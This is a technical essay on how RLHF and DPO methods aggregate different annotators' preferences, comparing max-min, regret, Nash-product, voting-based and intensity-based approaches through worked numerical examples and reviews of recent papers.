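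If β = 1 for everyone, p = 1/7 equalizes utility. But if annotator 1 has β = 6 and the others have β = 1, annotator 1's expected utility is only 1/7, while each of the others has 6/7. The objective still treats all three as equally well off because annotator 1 chose more carefully than the others.

Under max-min, noise in an annotator's labels can increase that annotator's influence. Tom's tiredness nearly eliminated the prose he likes when the rewards were summed without adjustment. If max-min chooses only between bullet points and prose, his tiredness raises the share of prose from one-half to five-sixths. A group with few labels can also gain influence, because a penalty on large rewards shrinks its fitted rewards.

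These figures leave out the KL penalty. With the penalty included, if the starting model gives A and B equally often, max-min on the fitted rewards still gives A a probability of exactly 1/7 for any τ below about 0.56. At τ = 1 the probability is 27%, the same as it would be without annotator 1.

### Choosing the zero point

Max-min needs a common zero point as well as a common scale. Adding 1 to all of annotator 1's rewards changes the equation to 1 + 6p = 1 − p, so p = 0 and the policy never writes a short reply. Subtracting 1 instead gives p = 2/7.

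We could try to avoid arbitrary constants by measuring everyone's reward from a meaningful point, but there are several candidates.

| Each person's zero point | Probability of A on fitted rewards | After range normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Their least favourite policy | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Their favourite policy | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| The starting model | Same as in the starting model | Same as in the starting model |

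If the zero is set at each person's favourite policy, rewards are negative and measure how much the person loses by not getting their way. Annotator 1 can lose six units and the others only one, so max-min now mostly gives annotator 1 what they want. If the zero is set at the starting model, any change makes someone worse off, so max-min keeps the starting model's behaviour, whatever the annotators' scales.

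If the developer doesn't choose a zero point, the reward model's internal features may determine it. Suppose annotator 1 loses one unit of reward for every 100 words and annotator 2 gains one. If the feature is the number of words, a 100-word reply gives them rewards of −1 and +1. If the feature is the number of words minus 200, the same reply gives them +1 and −1. Both versions predict the same choices, but annotator 1 is worse off under the first and annotator 2 under the second.

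Zhong and colleagues address part of this problem by adding the same positive constant to every party's rewards. They acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which policy is best. Under max-min, a shared constant does not affect which policy is best, but a change of features like the one above can.

A similar gap affects *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a method for removing annotators' biases towards features such as length. Comparisons show how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how biased they are as a group. The developer can either keep the starting model's rate of long answers or set a target rate, and Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative. Choosing a zero point for max-min is normative in the same way.

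### Later methods and their units

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced the lowest reward with the highest training loss. Their method takes the groups as given and tells the model which group each prompt comes from. It then minimizes

max_k L_k(π),

where L_k is the DPO loss, or IPO's squared loss, on group k's comparisons. Groups that accumulate high losses get more weight in later updates. (The paper abbreviates the method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.)

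Loss has the same unit and the same zero point (perfect prediction) for every group, but it measures how hard a group's choices are to predict. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.58 on someone who picks their preferred response 73% of the time, compared with 0.20 at 95%. A max-min objective based on loss therefore tends to give noisy groups more weight. If one group clicks at random, no model can get that group's loss below log 2, or about 0.69, which is every group's DPO loss before training. The untrained model therefore already minimizes the worst loss, however much the other groups could gain from training.

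The main experiment with real opinions could not reveal this problem. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They always labelled each country's most popular answer as preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, so a narrow majority looked as decisive as a large one. The method improved the worst country's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary IPO, mainly by giving more weight to two countries on which the model already did poorly.

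Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead minimize the largest regret. Their method, EM-DPO, gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group and trains a separate policy π_k for every group, weighting each annotator's comparisons by those probabilities. A second step looks for one policy that keeps the largest regret small, again with a KL penalty. Group k's regret is

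E_{π_k}[ r_k ] − E_π[ r_k ],

the reward it loses because the developer does not use its own policy.

Regret measures each annotator's reward relative to their own best policy, so any constant in r_k cancels, though the scale of r_k still matters. Ignoring the KL penalty, annotator 1's regret in the lottery is 6(1 − p) and the others' is p, so the largest regret is smallest at p = 6/7. With regret, a larger scale gives an annotator more influence, as it does in a sum. On simulated annotators based on surveys from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 with this method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. These figures are in the units of the learned rewards, so they show an improvement in utility for the worst-off country only if the units are comparable.

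*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses a reward with a fixed range, from 0 to 1. A model predicts how a group would answer a survey question, and the reward is the similarity between this prediction and the group's estimated answers. Each group keeps its data and returns only these scores. APPA tracks a running average h_k of each group's rewards and gives group k a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_k)/0.1). A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. When all groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

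APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On the international survey, it also produced a higher minimum score than training on the minimum alone, for all three models tested. This suggests that training only on the lowest-scoring group at each step is an inefficient way to help that group. However, with the smallest model on a US survey, training on the minimum gave a higher average score (0.82) than APPA (0.78).

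Similarity scores provide a common scale by definition, but they don't measure how much a group cares about the answer. A score of 0.8 counts the same for a group with strong views on a question as for a group that hardly cares how the model answers.

| Objective | What it compares | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Fitted reward | Set by the reward model | Noise unit |
| Group-robust optimization | Training loss | Perfect prediction | Unit of the loss |
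| Min-max regret | Loss from not using the group's own policy | That policy | Noise unit |
| APPA | Similarity to the group's answers | No similarity | Perfect similarity |
| Max-min gain | Improvement in reward | The starting model | Noise unit |

The worst-off group can differ depending on whether one measures gains or final levels. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports tests in which DPO brought models' answers closer to those of every group, while the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened. A developer who looked only at gains would see that every group benefited, but could miss the greater inequality in final levels.

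### Does max-min protect minorities?

The best argument for max-min is that an average can justify sacrificing a few people for a small benefit to many. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes this precise by comparing two policies. Moving from one to the other raises most preferences' rewards by Δ and lowers those of a hard-to-satisfy minority, with share ε, by the same amount. The average changes by

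(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ,

which is positive whenever the minority is smaller than half. Max-min rejects the move if the minority is already worst off. Group size makes no difference to it: a hundred more annotators like annotator 2 would leave the A–B lottery at p = 1/7.

This protection depends on how we measure who is worst off. Annotator 1 is a minority of one with apparently strong preferences, and max-min on fitted rewards gives that person short replies only one time in seven. When a minority cares intensely and its choices reflect that, its large reward scale can make it look well off. Measuring by regret would protect such a minority better, but would also favour people who merely choose more consistently.

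Max-min can also require everyone else to give up very large gains to spare the worst-off group any loss, however small. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the objective may be too conservative and offer a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average. Someone who thinks the worst off have absolute priority wouldn't consider that conservatism a flaw, provided the comparison of levels is correct.

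### Control by one unusual group

That proviso is hard to meet when one group's reward model fits badly. Suppose a fourth annotator clicks almost at random and has a fitted reward only 0.01 higher for long replies. This annotator, who has the weakest apparent preference, then determines the max-min policy, which solves 6p = 0.01(1 − p) and so writes long replies 99.8% of the time.

With a KL penalty, the problem is instead that the policy barely moves from the starting model. When τ = 1 and the starting model writes both kinds of reply equally often, the trained policy still writes short replies 49.75% of the time. The fourth annotator's reward can hardly rise, so moving away from the starting model gains almost nothing, and the other three annotators get almost no benefit from training.

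Defenders of max-min can reply that the estimate is at fault, not the principle of helping the worst off. Range normalization would return the lottery to p = 1/2, but the fourth annotator would then count as much as someone with a firm preference. Minimizing the largest regret would remove this annotator's control, since they can never lose more than 0.01. APPA limits any one group's control by giving every group some weight. Each remedy depends on another judgement about scale, so I think a developer should check whether the reward model for the group driving the updates is badly fitted before treating that group as the worst off.

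### Sensitivity to how the groups are drawn

Grouping annotators can change their scale even if nobody's choices change. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 share a reward model, and annotator 3 has a separate one. Annotator 1 picks short over long almost every time, and annotator 2 does so 27% of the time, so their pooled choices favour short replies 63% of the time and the group's fitted gap is 0.55. Max-min now solves 0.55p = 1 − p, which raises the probability of short replies from 14% to 65%. This happens because the shared model treats disagreement within the group as noise, which shrinks the fitted gap, and max-min gives more influence to groups with smaller gaps.

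Automatic clustering can mix noise with taste in the same way. If the current reward models match Ana and Ben, someone who mildly prefers short replies, picking them 60% of the time, will join Ben's group even though Ben prefers long ones. Ana's model assigns a very low probability to this person's frequent choices of the long reply, whereas Ben's model predicts a split closer to even.

If each annotator makes only one comparison, it may be impossible to recover the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues show that two equally large groups with opposite rewards produce an even split on every pair, just as annotators choosing at random would. Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can identify the distribution of rewards, given enough people and varied responses, but these are still only fitted rewards.

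A developer can avoid automatic clustering by choosing the groups in advance, and Zhong and colleagues assume that someone outside the training process has done so. This opens the choice to debate, and it makes sense when the groups have recognized interests, such as users with and without screen readers. Members of a group can still disagree, however. Treating every annotator as a separate group would avoid hiding that disagreement, but each reward model would have fewer labels, and one person's badly fitted model could control the objective.

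## Aggregation rules that ignore each person's scale

If a developer misjudges one person's reward scale, both the sum and max-min give that person the wrong amount of influence. Scale-invariant rules avoid this because their result stays the same when one person's rewards are multiplied by a positive number. The best known is the Nash product, which comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining.

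### The Nash product and its fallback

The rule starts from a fallback, the outcome people get if they fail to agree. If d_i is person i's reward under the fallback, the rule picks the policy π with the largest product of gains,

Π_i [ r_i(π) − d_i ],

among the policies that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. One person's scale still cancels, because multiplying person i's rewards by c multiplies every gain r_i(π) − d_i, and so every product, by c. A constant added to a person's rewards now cancels too, in the subtraction.

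*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) notes that people usually defend ignoring each person's scale by assuming that interpersonal comparisons are impossible. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proved that, given a fallback that is bad for everyone, the Nash product is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends their result to agents that act over many steps, provided at least four actions are available at each step. It also proves that with n people, the Nash product gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under max-min, which is a very weak guarantee when there are a thousand annotators.

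In the three-annotator example, let each person's fallback be their least favourite policy. The products of the three people's gains over their fallbacks are 0 for A (short), 0 for B (long) and 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 for C (medium), so C wins. If the policy can only mix A and B, and gives A with probability p, the product is 6p(1 − p)². It is largest at p = 1/3, and would still be largest there if the 6 were any other positive number. If the policy can mix all three, the product is largest with 58% medium replies, 42% long ones and no short ones.

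The probability of 1/3 is annotator 1's share of the population. If k of n people prefer one of two options, and that option is chosen with probability p, the product is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), which is largest at p = k/n. Each option's probability is therefore the fraction of people who prefer it, regardless of how strong their preferences are.

With more than two options, the relative sizes of each person's gaps still matter. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of two people dividing a pie. One person's utility equals their share x, and the other's is the square root of the remaining share, √(1 − x). The product of their utilities is largest at x = 2/3, so the person whose utility levels off gets a third of the pie. Multiplying that person's utility by 100 wouldn't change the split. For annotators, the relative gaps come from the logistic curve,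 so an error in the curve can still change the result.

A related rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. It divides the pie at x = 0.618. In the lottery between A and B, it chooses each reply half the time, as max-min does after range normalization, because it doesn't depend on how many people are on each side.

### How the fallback affects influence

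The starting model seems a natural fallback, since it is what users would have without preference training. With that fallback, the Nash product, like max-min, would keep the starting model's mix of A and B, because every change to the lottery between them hurts someone. Adding medium replies doesn't help, because in this example any change to a lottery over the three policies that benefits one person still hurts another.

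The rule has more to do if the starting model sometimes writes useless replies, which we can give everyone's lowest reward of 0. Suppose it writes short replies with probability s and long ones with probability l, and the rest are useless. If the new policy only mixes short and long replies, the Nash product gives short ones with probability

p = s + (1 − s − l) / 3.

Annotator 1 keeps the short replies that the starting model already wrote and gets a third of those that replace useless ones.

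| Starting model | Short replies after applying the rule |
|---|---|
| All useless | 33% |
| 60% short, 10% long, 30% useless | 70% |
| 10% short, 60% long, 30% useless | 20% |

A group that the starting model already serves well keeps that advantage. This may be reasonable in wage bargaining, where the fallback is what each side can get elsewhere. It is harder to justify when the fallback is the starting model, whose behavior depends on which text happened to be in the training data.

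Using everyone's worst outcome as the fallback has a different drawback. Adding policy D, which answers in capital letters, lowers annotator 3's worst reward from 0 to −4. The product for the lottery between A and B becomes 6p(1 − p)(5 − p), and the share of short replies that maximizes it rises from 33% to 47%. As under range normalization, annotator 3 loses influence over length because of a strong dislike of capitals.

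Zhong and colleagues replace the fallback with a constant K that they add to everyone's rewards. Multiplying one person's fitted rewards doesn't change K, so the scale no longer cancels. When K is large, log(K + r) is close to log K + r/K, and the product ranks policies almost as the sum does. With K = 10, the rule picks A when annotator 1's rewards have weight w = 1 and B when w = 0.2, as the sum does.

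### Ranking a policy by the share of policies it beats

The Borda count also ignores scale, but a policy can mix responses in any proportions, so there are infinitely many policies to rank. Alamdari and colleagues solve this by measuring volume. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat sides, and a policy's rank for one person is the fraction of the solid's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

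With one prompt and three replies, the solid is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. A person's favourite reply beats every lottery in the triangle, and their least favourite beats none. If the middle reply is a fraction m of the way from worst to best, it beats a fraction m of the lotteries, because those equal in value to it lie on a line from its corner to the opposite side, and this line cuts off a fraction m of the area. So C beats 67% of lotteries for annotator 1, 80% for annotator 2 and 20% for annotator 3.

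Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules to these fractions:

- **Volumetric Borda** adds them up. B scores 2, C scores 1.67 and A scores 1, and no mixture does better than B.
- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest fraction as high as possible. The result is about 28% short replies, 28% long and 44% medium, which each annotator prefers to half of all lotteries.
- **The proportional veto core** lets any group veto a share of policies equal to its share of the population. A policy is ruled out if, for example, 60% of people all prefer the same 41% of policies to it. To find an acceptable policy, each of the n people in turn strikes out the nth of the policies they like least, and the developer chooses from what remains.

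There is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives. One such policy is at the solid's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so each person likes the policy there at least as much as that share of the others. The centre doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the best policy can do far better.

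The volumetric Borda scores for A, B and C equal their range-normalized totals, and they are just as sensitive to which options are available. When D is added, C scores 2.72 and B still scores 2. This sensitivity is a serious problem for language models because most possible strings of text are nonsense. If every string counted equally, any sensible reply would beat nearly every alternative for every person. A developer would have to compare replies that some model actually writes, and the choice of model would then affect the ranking.

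Some of these rules are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues show that, given a way to estimate volumes, one can efficiently find a policy in the veto core or a nearly optimal quantile-fair policy. Finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, even approximately, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They leave open how hard volumetric Borda is to compute, and say that the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions.

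Their experiments simulate inspectors who monitor five warehouses. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses, and the size of each person's penalties is random. The table shows the Gini index (0 means perfect equality) of people's returns after range normalization.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.21 |
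| Volumetric Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

One person's preferences had almost no effect under the sum. But the Gini index is calculated from normalized returns, so the comparison assumes that differences in penalties don't matter. If some people do lose more from an incident, it is right to protect their warehouses first, as the sum does. The experiment also leaves out the range-normalized sum, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using volumes.

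Alamdari and colleagues assume that we observe each person's best policy, which reveals neither the scale nor the zero point of that person's reward. They argue that rules that ignore scale are therefore strongly preferable. Shirali and colleagues instead argue for weighted sums, but their argument depends on everyone having the same known noise. If the noise parameter β_i differs between people, Alamdari and colleagues' account describes the problem better.

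### Maximal lotteries and noisy choice rates

The rules above need each person's rewards or rankings. Other rules need only the share of comparisons that each response wins, so a developer can use them on anonymous data. The most prominent is the maximal lottery, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the policy always gives that response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each response a third of the time.

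Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery by treating it as one player in a game against another policy. (This method is unrelated to the Nash product, though both are named after John Nash.) *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a version that also applies a KL penalty to both players for moving away from the starting model.

These methods use no rewards, and they are scale-free when the choice rates come from people's rankings. Two of the three annotators rank B above both alternatives, so the maximal lottery based on rankings chooses B. But real annotators choose noisily. In their actual comparisons, the annotators choose A over B 51% of the time and over C 55% of the time, so the maximal lottery chooses A. If annotator 1 had the same utilities but chose five times less carefully, B would beat both alternatives and the maximal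 lottery would choose B. The result therefore still depends on β, as it does in pooled training.

Maximal lotteries fix pooled training's problem with near-duplicates. If we add a copy of B, A still beats every alternative, so the maximal lottery still chooses A.

The result can also depend on which responses are sampled. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) computes the policy for each prompt by sampling responses from the starting model, estimating how often each would beat each of the others, and solving for the maximal lottery among them. If the sample contains no short reply, C wins because it beats B 58% of the time. The method needs more samples when the starting model rarely produces good responses.

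### Reflecting disagreement in the mix of responses

A maximal lottery can change completely when a few people change their minds. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a population split almost evenly between two responses. Without a KL penalty, both pooled training and Nash learning always give the response that slightly more people prefer. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. For two responses, Nash learning then multiplies the first response's starting odds by exp((p − ½)/τ), where p is its win rate and τ is the strength of the penalty. With p = 51%, τ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the policy gives the first response 52% of the time.

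Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal this share. If half the population ranks the options A > B > C and the other half C > B > A, people split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if half rank the options B > A > C and the other half C > A > B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second.

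The comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each alternative, so their share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate, u. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to u. For the three annotators, their rule gives these policies:

| Choice rates from | Short | Long | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Noisy choices | 37% | 30% | 33% |
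| Noisy choices, annotator 1 five times less careful | 30% | 36% | 34% |

If people always choose according to their ranking, the rule guarantees each response at least 1/Σu (here three-quarters) of its first-choice share. In the second row, two-thirds of the annotators still rank long replies first, but noise in their choices has made long replies the rarest kind.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's picks beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for pooled training and 77% for Nash learning. But the proportional rule gave every film a probability of at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first, while the other two methods gave some people's favourites no chance. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under pooled training, 1 point under Nash learning,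 and less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional rule that favours popular films more strongly.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement among annotators with a set of reward functions instead of one policy. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score the first response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Calibration depends only on how each function ranks the two responses, so the function's scale has no effect. A developer can then tune one model for each function and show users several answers, let them pick a model, or draw a model at random for each request.

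A fairly small set of reward functions is enough. If we could pick k annotators at random and use their true rewards, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the typical error would be 10 percentage points or less. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, and many different sets fit the same data. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often. This could exclude dangerous views, but also a small group with unusual needs.

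Their definition assumes that each annotator always prefers the same response in a pair. Carla prefers bullet points and Tom prefers prose, but Tom is tired and chooses less consistently, so 65% of the pooled vote goes to bullet points. A calibrated set would therefore give bullet points 65% of the weight, although the two people are evenly split.

Asking each annotator several times and recording their majority choice would remove most of this effect. With nine independent answers, Tom's majority would favour prose 89% of the time, compared with 69% for a single answer. This requires annotator identities and many more labels. A nearly indifferent annotator would still cast a full vote for a side chosen almost by chance.

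### The cost of ignoring intensity

A vote between A and B favours B whether annotator 1 would lose 6 units of utility or 600. Suppose nine users slightly prefer answers with a decorative layout, and a tenth uses a screen reader that can't parse it. On this single question, every ranking rule that treats people equally and follows the majority will choose the decorative layout. Quantile fairness and the Nash product would mix the two layouts, but they would produce the same mix if the tenth user merely disliked the decoration.

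Defenders of ranking rules can reply that no trustworthy data on intensity exist, so the alternative is to rely on numbers that may only measure how carefully people choose. The reply has some force. Suppose a developer knows which of two options each person prefers, and has no reason to think that one side cares more. If the expected utility gap is g on both sides, and m of n people prefer the first option, its expected advantage in total utility is

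mg − (n − m)g = (2m − n)g.

This is positive whenever m is more than half, so a majority vote is the best guess even for someone who wants to maximize total utility. Ignoring scale also prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, though they can still gain by misreporting their rankings. Alamdari and colleagues note that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no reasonable voting rule can prevent this entirely.

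But the argument fails when we have reason to think one side has more at stake. If the minority's expected gap is k times the majority's, the minority's option has the higher expected total whenever the minority makes up more than 1/(1 + k) of the population. For a minority of 30%, a ratio above about 2.3 is enough. In the screen-reader case, a developer can be confident that the ratio is much larger, even without data on choice rates, because the screen-reader user can't read the version the others prefer, while the others only find the readable version a little plainer.

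A developer also does not always need an exact scale. With β = 1 for annotators 2 and 3, A has the highest total utility whenever annotator 1's β is below 2. If the developer has good evidence that annotator 1 is at most one and a half times as careful as the others, that is enough to choose A. A ranking rule does not use that evidence and would choose B.

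## Ratings, willingness to pay and response times as measures of preference strength

Choices alone can't show that annotator 1 is at most one and a half times as careful as the others, so a developer needs other evidence. Annotators can say how strongly they prefer a response or what they would pay for it, and annotation software can record how long they take to choose. We need to ask whether each measure shows the relative strength of one person's preferences, for example whether Ana cares more about brevity than about tone. We also need to ask whether it allows comparisons between people, for example whether Ana cares more about short replies than Ben does about long ones.

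### Turning "much better" into a margin

Many annotation forms already ask about strength. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators chose among four labels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) describes a change to the reward model's loss that uses these labels. For each comparison, the loss becomes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m ),

where the margin m is larger for stronger labels. With m = 3, a chosen response that is already 3 units ahead adds as much to the loss as a tied pair would in ordinary training, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Meta found that the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs with strong labels. It also split the rewards into a high cluster and a low one, especially when the margins were large. For the next generation of models, Meta dropped the margin because, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, its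 benefit shrank as the data grew.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset scores "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the margin loss with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by this score. Scaling has the same effect as including every "much better" comparison three times. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the right response, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7.

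Fixed margins also made little difference in a more recent test. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) trained a small model using DPO with fixed margins, and an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO only 50.6% of the time. The paper got larger gains by also learning a scale for each prompt, but this scale carries no information about individual annotators. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) infers a scale for each comparison from choices alone, as MixDPO does, so it adds no new evidence about how strongly people feel.

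### How strong labels bring influence

Suppose Ana always picks the short reply and calls it "much better", while Ben always picks the long one and calls it "slightly better". They make equally many comparisons. Under the margin loss, the pooled reward gap d in favour of the short reply minimizes

−log σ(d − 3) − log σ(−d − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(3 − d) = σ(1 + d), so d = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Under the scaled loss, Ana's choices count three times as much as Ben's, so d = log 3, or about 1.1. With τ and the starting model as before, the tuned model gives the short reply 73% of the time when d = 1 and 75% when d = log 3. If Ben had also written "much better", the two replies would have tied. Anyone who habitually uses the end of the scale therefore gains influence, whether or not they care more.

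The two losses differ more when the groups are unequal in size. If Ana's side always writes "much better" and Ben's always writes "slightly better", Ana's side needs at least 77 comparisons for every 100 of Ben's to win under the margin loss, but only 34 under the scaled loss. A margin can't raise one comparison's push on the reward gap above 1, while scaling multiplies the push by three.

In practice, the HelpSteer datasets filter out most direct conflicts of this kind. Nvidia collects three to five annotations for each pair, keeps the three closest together, and drops the pair if those three span more than two points. It then averages the three and drops the pair if the average rounds to 0. When a pair has only three annotations, it is kept only if all three favor the same response, because any mix of directions either spans more than two points or has an average that rounds to 0. Before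 this filtering, agreement on direction and strength was only moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). The filter prevents one strong label from outvoting two weak ones on the same pair by removing the disagreement from the data.

Strong labels can still shift influence between groups that judge different pairs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that some groups of annotators gave mostly firm judgements while others hedged. They suggest that one annotation company may train its staff to be more decisive, or that some prompts may be easier and produce smaller differences between responses. Comparing the new data with the earlier dataset makes either explanation hard to accept alone.

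| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Labels cluster around |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 |

HelpSteer2-Preference and the code data came from the same company and the same source of prompts, yet their labels look quite different. This may be because bugs in code make one response clearly better, or because the company's instructions changed between the projects, but we can't determine which from the labels.

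### What labels add if people use words alike

Strength labels contain more information than these losses use. Suppose annotator i gains g_i in utility from their preferred response, and calls it "much better" whenever their momentary impression of the gap exceeds a threshold c_i. Then

P(picks it) = σ( β_i g_i ) and P(calls it much better) = σ( β_i (g_i − c_i) ).

The difference between the two log-odds is β_i c_i. As before, Ana picks the short reply 95% of the time, and suppose she calls it "much better" 73% of the time. Ben picks the long one 73% of the time. The table shows two possible rates at which he calls it "much better".

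| | Log-odds of picking it | Log-odds of "much better" | β_i c_i | Utility gap, in thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ben, if he says it 27% of the time | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ben, if he says it 62% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

If Ana and Ben share a threshold for saying "much better", we can use the labels to separate how much each cares from how carefully each chooses, which we couldn't do from their choices alone. With the lower rate, Ben is as careful as Ana and cares a third as much. With the higher rate, he is a quarter as careful and cares more than she does. But if Ben says "much better" at half the gap that Ana would require, Ana cares more in both cases. We therefore need to know how each annotator uses the labels before we can use them to account for noise. Khorasani and colleagues similarly point out that if the boundaries between labels can vary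 freely from prompt to prompt, they can absorb any change in the prompt's scale.

The calculation also needs one person's choice rates, which require repeated judgements or many similar pairs from that person. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an unusually dense dataset, with 25 strong-or-weak preference judgements on each of 500 pairs, but these show how judgements vary across people rather than how consistently one person chooses.

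Khorasani and colleagues tried to test whether strength labels are informative by holding out one annotator's judgement on each HelpSteer3 pair and checking whether it agreed with the others. It agreed 96% of the time when the others' labels averaged at most 1.5 in strength, and 100% of the time when they averaged more. But Nvidia's filter guarantees the 100%, because it excludes any three labels that span more than two points. If two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one of them chose 2 or 3, and an opposing third label would have exceeded that limit. To be informative, the test would have to use the unfiltered annotations.

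### Scores from 0 to 100

Numerical ratings make differences in style easier to see. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on everyone in PRISM and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants,

rating = a_i · r + b_i + error.

The slope a_i describes how far participant i spreads their ratings for a given difference in reward, and the offset b_i describes how generous they are overall. Since most people supply few ratings, the method pulls each person's line towards the average line. Compared with using one line for everyone, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%.

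So most of the improvement comes from each person's zero point, which makes no difference to a sum of rewards. The slopes do matter for a sum, but they are ambiguous. Someone with a steep slope might use extreme numbers freely, care a great deal, or share the tastes that the reward model learned. Someone whose tastes differ from the shared reward will have a slope near zero, however wide a range of numbers they use. Dividing everyone's ratings by their slopes to equalize rating styles would therefore greatly inflate these dissenters' ratings. Raj instead multiplies the shared reward by the slopes, both to predict ratings and to correct the rewards used in training policies, so a slope near zero shrinks a dissenter's rewards.

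### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice rates treat a spelling error like dangerous medical advice, and propose asking annotators to put amounts of money on their preferences instead. They start from an impossibility theorem, which shows that no algorithm given only which response is better on each prompt can always select the most preferred model.

Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes a better poem. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other cares more about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

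The theorem assumes that a developer's preferences over whole models are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy the independence condition of expected-utility theory. Such preferences can be represented by a sum of rewards across prompts. The theorem also assumes that the data record only the direction of each preference, without informative noise. If choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with a constant β, choice rates would show how much each prompt matters, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

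Whitfill and Slocum therefore need separate evidence that choice rates are a poor guide to preference strength. Some of their evidence is weak. They say that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths, and that the amounts people state are more peaked than this. But the model describes the errors in repeated choices on one pair and doesn't specify how preference strengths should vary from pair to pair.

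One alternative asks annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Training then minimizes the squared difference between that amount and the reward gap between the two responses. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, an improvement they would pay $5 for is worth exactly five times as much to them as one they would pay $1 for.

Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgements. Only one of them judged each training item, so the data don't show how different people value the same improvement. The labelers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts are therefore not just noise, though we would expect a model trained on dollar amounts to be better at predicting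 them.

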